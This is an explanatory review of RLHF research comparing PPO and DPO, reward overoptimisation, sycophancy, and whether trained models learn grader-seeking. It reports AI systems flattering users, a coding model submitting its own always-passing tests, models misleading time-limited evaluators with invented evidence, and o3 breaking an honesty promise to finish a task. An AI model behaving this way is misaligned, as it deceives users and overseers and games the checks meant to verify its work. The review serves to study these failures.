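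Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn a simple rule than a complicated one, even when they are large enough to learn both. The comparisons may therefore be enough to teach a reward model a fairly simple rule for judging answers. Reinforcement learning can then find the best policy for that rule without more human data. Together, the two stages in effect search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but generalise badly. The proof that the two methods are equivalent does not apply when they search different sets of policies.

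A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries does not take a large network.

The explanation also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The team tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words to choose, writing needs hardly any planning, so it should be about as simple as judging. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. Online training raised the win rate by about 1 point at most.
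- **Matching a reference summary.** The team replaced the raters with ROUGE-L, a formula that scores a summary by how many of its words appear in the same order in a human-written one. A perfect judge would need to know the human-written summary of each post, and anything that knew it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

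Both results matched the predictions, but other explanations fit them too. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post probably differ little, so sampling new ones would add little under any theory. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to guess the wording of a human-written summary from the post alone. It may have done this poorly, and an inaccurate reward model makes online training useless whether or not judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

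The theory also predicts that the gap will close with enough human comparisons, because they would determine the best policy directly. The gap showed no sign of closing in these experiments, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to having too little data. All the tests involved short summaries, and GPT-4o judged most of them. The team claims only that it found less evidence against the theory than against the other explanations, which is a fair description of the results.

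### When fresh answers matter most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that the value of fresh answers depends on how far the policy has to move. In one setting they rewarded very short answers, which the reference model seldom wrote. In another they rewarded answers of about average length, which it wrote often. They trained a policy with PPO on 64 answers at a time and varied how many answers it wrote between rounds of updates. The more it wrote at once, the more out of date the later ones were by the time PPO used them.

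Fresher samples made training faster and more successful when the reward favoured short answers, but made little difference when it favoured answers of average length. Their advantage was also larger when the comparisons used to train the reward model came mostly from answers unlike the reference model's.

These results suggest how fresh answers could help without adding information. If good answers are rare under the reference model, a fixed set of comparisons may contain few pairs in which both answers are good. As the policy improves, it produces more good answers, and the reward model can rank them against each other. To do so, it must still extend the old comparisons to a new kind of answer, and Lin and colleagues found that separate reward models are better at this.

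One of these experiments does bear on PPO itself. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO could train on each batch eight times without performing worse, while too many passes harmed a simpler method that imitates the best of several samples. They attribute PPO's robustness to clipping, so clipping may be useful when developers want to reuse answers, although Ahmadian and colleagues found that it made little difference in their runs.

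### PPO and DPO compared directly

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods most broadly. The researchers trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on five sets of human comparisons. For each set, DPO trained the model on the comparisons directly, while PPO used the same prompts and a reward model trained on the same comparisons. The table shows the average score over 11 tests of different skills, and the score for safety alone. Before this training, the model scored 56.8 on average and 91.8 for safety.

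| Source of comparisons | DPO, average | PPO, average | DPO, safety | PPO, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar (AI judgements) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback (AI judgements) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

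PPO was ahead every time, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, possibly because PPO models more often worked through problems step by step. It scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where both methods made the model less safe but PPO reduced safety less.

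The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 different datasets, the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer who has to choose between PPO and better comparisons should probably choose the comparisons.

Xu and colleagues found larger differences. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. On a set of safety comparisons, DPO's results depended heavily on the model it started from. In the next table, separate models scored the answers, and helpfulness is relative to a public model trained on the same data.

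| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| The same, then SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Four rounds of DPO on fresh answers ranked by a reward model | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| SFT on general instructions, then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

DPO did badly when the stored answers were unlike those the starting model would write. Fresh answers and a reward model made it as safe as PPO, which supports the view that they produce much of PPO's advantage. It was still less helpful than PPO, so either PPO's own method or some other difference between the runs contributed the rest of the advantage.

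Xu and colleagues report their largest gaps between PPO and DPO in competitive programming. On the harder of two sets of problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. The reward came from running the programs, so the result is only weak evidence about human judgements.

The same study shows that a poor set-up can make PPO look bad. On the easiest problems in the other set, the SFT model solved 38.6%. A basic version of PPO with small batches reduced this to 18.0%. Standardising the advantages, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. The same changes made little difference on dialogue. Differences in tuning could therefore explain why Rafailov and colleagues found DPO ahead while later teams, who put more work into PPO, found PPO ahead.

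Developers can also combine the two methods by ranking fresh answers with a reward model and training on them with the DPO loss, as in the online arm of the Pythia experiment. This requires no value model and only occasional new samples. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also treat training on stored answers and training on the model's own answers as complementary stages. They conclude that progress depends more on how developers combine such stages than on any single objective.

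Unlike standard DPO, PPO can also use unrated prompts. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO raised the score on a school mathematics test from 46% to 62% when they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and training prompts from the same source as the test. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, training on mathematics prompts gave worse results than training on the prompts used to train the reward model, perhaps because the reward model was inaccurate on unfamiliar prompts.

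Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not improve overall results, even with the larger reward model. For a policy based on Llama 3, the average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

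## What happens when the reward model misjudges answers?

If the reward model scores a bad kind of answer too highly, PPO makes that kind of answer more common. The change spreads to other questions through the policy's shared parameters, as an improvement would. The reward model's score can therefore keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Developers can limit the damage in several ways, but most do not help if the raters made the same mistake as the reward model.

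### How training finds the errors

Purely random errors in the scores slow progress but do not make answers worse. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Quality then still rises with the score, but half as fast. An answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average, because error accounts for the other point.

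Quality can fall if the reward model badly overrates a rare kind of answer. Suppose the reference model answers a question soundly 99.9% of the time, for a score of 1. In the other 0.1% of cases it gives a confident wrong answer, for a score of 3. The formula for the best policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), gives these results:

| Penalty weight β | Wrong answers after training |
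|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 96% |

Suppose the reward model overrates a wrong answer that the reference model gives about once in 1,000 answers. A developer who checked the reward model on 100 of the reference model's answers would miss this error about nine times out of ten. PPO can reinforce the wrong answer only after sampling it, but a run that samples hundreds of thousands of answers gives rare errors many chances to appear.

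### Measuring the decline

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this effect. Having people judge answers throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing.

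PPO then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a small reward model's scores, usually with no KL penalty, while the team tracked the gold score. The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, closely following the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The paper calls the two constants α and β, but they are a and b here because β already stands for the penalty weight. The curve cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but it predicted later parts of the runs well from earlier parts.

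The slope of the curve is a − b · log d − b, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b · d. The table uses made-up constants to show the curve's shape, with a = 0.5 throughout.

| KL divergence | Gold score, b = 0.2 | Gold score, b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| 200 | −0.42 | 1.45 |

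With b at 0.2, quality peaks at a divergence of about 20, and by 148 the policy is no better than when it started. With b at 0.15, quality peaks at about 106. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so a modest improvement in the reward model allowed much more training before quality fell.

Gao and colleagues relate a mainly to random error, and b mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better across the range the raters saw, so the reward model learns to favour length. PPO then pushes the policy to lengths at which extra words no longer help.

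The study used best-of-n sampling with a small reward model to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The small model's top choice out of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the small model and 0.48 with the gold judge. The top choice out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the small model and −0.34 with the gold judge. The top choice out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold judge scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold judge therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiment could measure only the gap between the two models, not the gap between the gold judge and what people want.

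The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, although it let the policy reach a higher score from the small reward model. A run with the penalty followed the same curve of gold score against divergence but stopped earlier along it, so the penalty affected quality much as ending the run early would. The team warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

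Training reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so it did not exploit the reward model's errors any faster.

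### What later work has changed

These experiments date from 2022 and used labels with no disagreement between raters. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall on open models, even when they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The pattern is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models or to perfectly consistent raters.

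Overoptimisation also occurs in methods other than PPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two similar methods. As the models moved further from the reference model, GPT-4's preference for their summaries rose and then fell, and the 2022 curve fitted these results well. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak, the models often performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately.

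Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues later supplied one by fitting a curve of diminishing returns, which still held when random noise changed a third of the judgements. They did not test it with PPO.

The move away from KL penalties in training reasoning models does not show that training on human preferences can do without them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a large run with plain PPO that improved reasoning without a penalty, but that run's reward came from fixed rules, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

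### When agreement scores higher than correction

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with what a user believes, even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a reward model increases it, and their result applies to any trait. Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not. In the formula for the best policy, Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. The trait's average under that policy is therefore the reference model's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the trait's original average gives

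change in the trait's rate = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z.

The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than answers without it. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries with exp(r/β) across the reference model's own answers. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so it writes exp(βr).)

In the example of the wrong date, giving the point to agreement at β = 0.5 cut corrections from 40% to 8%. The rule gives the same change. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × (e² − 1), or 1.53, and dividing it by Z, which is 4.83, gives a rise in agreement of 0.32, or 32 percentage points.

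If β is large, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the rule becomes simple. Agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. With a smaller β, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is especially flattering, scores 3. Agreement averages only 0.3, yet its rate changes as follows from the original 60%:

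| Penalty weight β | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 89% |

Light training makes this model more honest, but stronger training on the same scores makes it sycophantic. A developer who compared only the average scores, or tested only a lightly trained version, would expect the final model to be more honest.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's tilt towards agreement back to the raters. If the model fits their choices well, its average tilt depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, so strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, and 99% prefer correction in the tenth. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward model will slightly favour correction on average, even though most raters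 preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. The second cause should be strongest when the user also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect users' ratings to produce more sycophantic models than other people's ratings, but they have not tested this.

One study tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. It used factual questions with a mistaken suggestion from the user added, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other cases the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128. The answers that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

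As predicted, choosing from more answers in best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than an SFT model over the whole set of prompts.

This is good evidence that reward models often contain the tilt, but it does not show how much of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from it. The researchers told the model which side to take, so its answers may differ from those it would write without that instruction. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum. The PPO comparison used finished models and did not isolate the tilt as the cause.

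### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

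A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, to which the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither account names PPO or any other algorithm. The explanation is the company's early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed one change at a time.

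The tests before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of judgement that the new reward used, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing the reward's flaws. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

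### Raters who become easier to mislead

In the gold-judge experiments, the judge is right by assumption. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when the judge is a person with limited time. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs.

The model answered each question by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming problems, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple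 tests.

The team then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the models' outputs were correct. Readers had three minutes for each question, and programmers had ten for each program. They did not know which model had produced each output, and they earned more for accurate judgements.

| Measure | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
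|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate before PPO | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after PPO | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before PPO | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after PPO | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. After a model was trained with the specific reward, readers judged its answers less accurately than if they had tossed a coin. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

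The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the original model's, and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's attempt passed 58% and had an error that was easy to spot.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than PPO, caused the problem. The study covers small models, two kinds of task and short time limits, and only 10 people judged the programs. It shows that training can make errors harder to detect, but it doesn't show whether a model comes to pursue approval as a goal.

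### Limiting how far the policy moves

Adding a KL penalty or stopping training early keeps the policy to answers that the reward model judges fairly accurately. Neither corrects a wrong score, and both prevent improvements that require a larger change in the policy. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty alone could eliminate overoptimisation in PPO, but only at a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

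*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a starker example, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks by submitting a wrong solution with its own test function that always passed. Without a KL penalty, it did this in up to half of its answers. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing the model from learning anything useful, and its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

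To stop early, developers need to know when quality has peaked, and the reward model's score cannot tell them. They can have people judge samples during the run, or watch for warning signs such as longer answers and growing divergence from the starting model, as Zheng and colleagues recommended. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that developers need to combine limits on the policy's movement with better rewards, because strong enough training will still exploit a slightly improved reward, and limiting the policy's movement cannot fix a bad reward.

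### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers can also repeat the cycle of comparisons and training, so that the new reward model's training data includes answers unlike those used to train the old one. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict that, if k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score rises by b · d · log k. With b at 0.2 and a total distance of 10, four rounds would raise it from 0.39 to 3.17.

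The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the method over four rounds of PPO, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a larger reward model in place of raters. After one round, the true score became negative once the divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the SFT model each round, the score stayed positive after four rounds even at high divergence. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained.

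Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, and was clearly better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was safer than continuing from the previous policy, which often could not recover once it had overoptimised. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits how far the policy can eventually improve.

New comparisons help only if the raters judge the new answers correctly. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the same people, working under the same time limits, would have approved more wrong answers in a second round of rating than in the first.

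### Using several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points tend to give similar scores to a familiar answer but different scores to a strange one. Coste and colleagues trained five such models and combined their scores cautiously, using either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose that five reward models score a strange answer 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and all score an ordinary answer 0.9. The strange answer's average is 1.0, so averaging alone would still reward the one model's mistake. Taking the lowest score gives the strange answer 0.4, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives it about 0.5, so both of these cautious methods rank the ordinary answer higher.

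With best-of-n, the cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, and final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With PPO, they reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. That penalty was a twentieth of the weight a single reward model needed, and it did not noticeably reduce quality.

Running five large reward models takes a lot of computing power. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one network three scoring layers, which did about as well in PPO training as three separate models. Neither version helps against an error that all the reward models share. If raters prefer flattery, five reward models trained on their choices will all score flattery highly.

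### Correcting the reward

If developers know what the reward model overrates, they can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest deduction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. For each prompt with a false belief, it is

λ = β · log( average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers / the same average over correcting answers ),

or zero if that is negative. In the example with the occasional flattering answer, λ is 0.86 at β = 0.5, even though agreement already has the lower average score. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, the one trained with this deduction is closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

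Shapira and colleagues proved this result but did not train a model with the deduction. The deduction also requires a program that detects agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when the belief is only implied. PPO could train the chatbot to exploit that program's mistakes too.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and deducted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its multiple-choice results did not change. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the deduction had caused both changes.

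Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know every answer's true quality. This is because the damage appears only in the new answers that the trained policy writes. Developers therefore need to examine those answers and measure several traits at once. None of the 30 published corrections the team reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked without shifting the problem elsewhere.

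### Written rules and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support replacing some human ratings with explicit rules or with a model that applies them. If sycophancy comes from raters' preferences, a judge that follows a rule such as "correct factual errors politely" would not necessarily favour sycophantic answers. They did not compare the two kinds of feedback, so this remains untested in their work.

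A written rule has an effect only if the reward or the tests enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The judge that applies a rule can also make mistakes. The proof by Lamparth and colleagues covers scores based on written criteria as well as scores learned from comparisons. The coding model that wrote its own passing tests exploited an automatic grader.

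## Does the model learn what raters value, or to seek approval?

Good behaviour in training cannot show whether a chatbot has learned what raters value or how to work out what will score well. The strongest evidence of the second comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The team, from OpenAI and the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in its training. Later versions adapted more to what they had learned about their grader. But that training was meant to improve the model's capabilities, not to fit it to human preferences, and an attempt to reproduce the effect in an open model failed.

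### Two policies that write the same answers

Suppose a user gives the wrong date for a battle, and raters prefer answers that correct it. A helpful policy recalls the right date and corrects the user because the user's date is wrong. A reward-seeking policy writes the same correction because it works out that its grader, which in chatbot training is the reward model, will score that answer highest. If the two policies give every training answer the same probability, they receive the same rewards and the same KL penalty.

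A helpful policy and a reward-seeking policy behave differently when a user repeats a misconception that most raters share. The helpful policy corrects it, while the reward-seeking policy agrees, because agreement should score higher. If the training prompts contained no such misconceptions, training could not have distinguished between the two policies. If they did, the reward model would have given the reward-seeking policy higher scores.

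Better grading may not solve this. If experts re-rated the answers about the misconception, the reward-seeking policy could learn that corrections now score higher and write them for that reason. As Højmark and colleagues point out, training does not penalise a policy that predicts its grader correctly. Such a policy may also pass alignment tests, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model will behave well without a grader.

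Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles in a video game was hacking its reward, but had no concept of reward. A coding model is reward-seeking without hacking if it considers faking its test results but solves the problem properly because it predicts that the grader would notice.

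A sycophantic chatbot may have only a habit of agreeing. The models that Wen and colleagues trained won more approval without becoming more accurate, but that alone does not show that they were reward-seeking.

### What the update strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE need not produce a model that aims at reward. The essay sets a demanding standard for a "reward optimizer", which must reliably choose reward over completing the task when it can't have both. If the task is eating pizza, the agent must prefer getting the reward to eating the pizza.

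PPO's formula supports part of this argument because it doesn't add the goal of scoring highly. The score affects only which token probabilities PPO raises or lowers, and the policy never receives it as input. If the model corrected a user because it recalled a date and tends to correct mistakes, a positive advantage strengthens both the recall and the tendency.

But if the correction came from predicting what the grader wants, the same update strengthens the prediction and the tendency to act on it. A network trained with PPO may learn to plan ahead, even though PPO itself does not. Chatbots are also more likely than game-playing programs to start with the necessary knowledge, because their pretraining text includes descriptions of how developers train and grade chatbots.

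If the value model shares the policy's network, PPO also trains that network to predict the reward, but the output that makes the prediction does not choose tokens.

Whether the model learns what raters value or learns to seek approval depends on which computations already produce some of the policy's answers, and on which of those earn the most reward. How PPO works is not enough to settle the question.

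### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that a model can pursue without extra reasoning about how to achieve some other goal. Reward-seeking is also useful on every kind of prompt, unlike a habit such as correcting dates, which helps on only a few.

Suppose each kind of prompt has its own useful habit, which produces 1% of the answers to prompts of that kind. Reward-seeking produces only 0.01% of answers, but on every kind of prompt. Answers produced by either always earn the reward. The table shows how many rewarded answers each would produce at these starting rates, out of 100,000 training answers.

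| Kinds of prompt | From each habit | From reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

With more than 100 kinds of prompt, PPO reinforces reward-seeking more often than any single habit. If reward-seeking started out ten times as rare, this would take more than 1,000 kinds. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model, where enough extra variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer. The boundary between where reward-seeking becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its initial frequency and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

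Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The paper is about reinforcement learning in general, not PPO on human preferences specifically.

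However, working out what the user needs is also useful on almost every prompt, so variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over helpfulness. A chatbot that has just been through SFT probably works out what the user needs far more often than it reasons about graders.

A result from Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, helps to compare the two strategies. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has a weight wᵢ, which is its share of the answers, and an average reward rᵢ. Training adjusts a number ηᵢ for each policy, and the weights are proportional to exp(ηᵢ). Under the plain policy gradient,

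rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄),

where R̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. They prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with the most weight keeps increasing its lead.

Suppose that a model's answers are helpful 60% of the time, reward-seeking 30% and careless 10%, and that careless answers get no reward. The table compares an accurate grader with one that mistakenly gives reward-seeking answers 10% more reward than helpful ones.

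| Policy | Starting weight | Reward, accurate grader | Change in η | Reward, flawed grader | Change in η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 60% | 1 | +0.060 | 1 | +0.042 |
| Reward-seeking | 30% | 1 | +0.030 | 1.1 | +0.051 |
| Careless | 10% | 0 | −0.090 | 0 | −0.093 |

Errors in the reward model can give reward-seeking an advantage over helpfulness. With a flawed reward model, the reward-seeking policy gains faster from the start and eventually overtakes the helpful policy, whose lead would grow if the reward model were accurate.

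The calculation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and a real network is not a mixture of fixed policies. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also illustrates how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning can affect the outcome, through "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

### A model with two built-in policies

Barzdukas and colleagues also showed how training can improve results on one set of questions while ruining them on another. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3, an open model with 1 billion parameters, two ways of answering multiple-choice questions. Each question was labelled A or B. As "Alice", the model answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. The training data contained equal numbers of Alice and Bob examples, and afterwards the model used each name about half the time.

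They then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given as Alice | About 50% | About 100% |
| Correct answers, label A | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers, label B | 40% | 0% |

The test questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. Training had selected Alice because Alice earned more reward, and this also selected Alice's refusals. Training on label B instead selected Bob. The team found the same pattern in three other models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

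Newer training questions did not fix a similar problem. In another version, the team labelled questions by year and included policies that refused to answer anything after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved the results for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

The researchers put these failures into the model, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. The model did not need to reason about a grader. The experiments rewarded checkable answers, and the paper's main text does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm. They are still relevant to PPO because any policy gradient method can select between tendencies that earlier training created.

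### Changing what o3 had learned about its grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measured this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changed.

The obvious method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The team therefore used further training to change what the model had learned:

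1. A language model wrote thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a grader that rewards one behaviour and another authority that prefers the opposite.
2. The team trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies did the same tasks, and the team compared how often they showed the behaviour.

The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

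The test includes a second authority because an earlier version without one failed. A model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. A model might similarly follow a grader's preference because it infers that users share it. If the documents say that users have the opposite preference, that inference can't explain the model's behaviour.

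The team measured the difference between the copies in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the behaviour) − logit(rate when the other authority prefers it),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

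They then applied it to o3 at several points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, they looked at style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader generally rose during the run, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

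In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards completion | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
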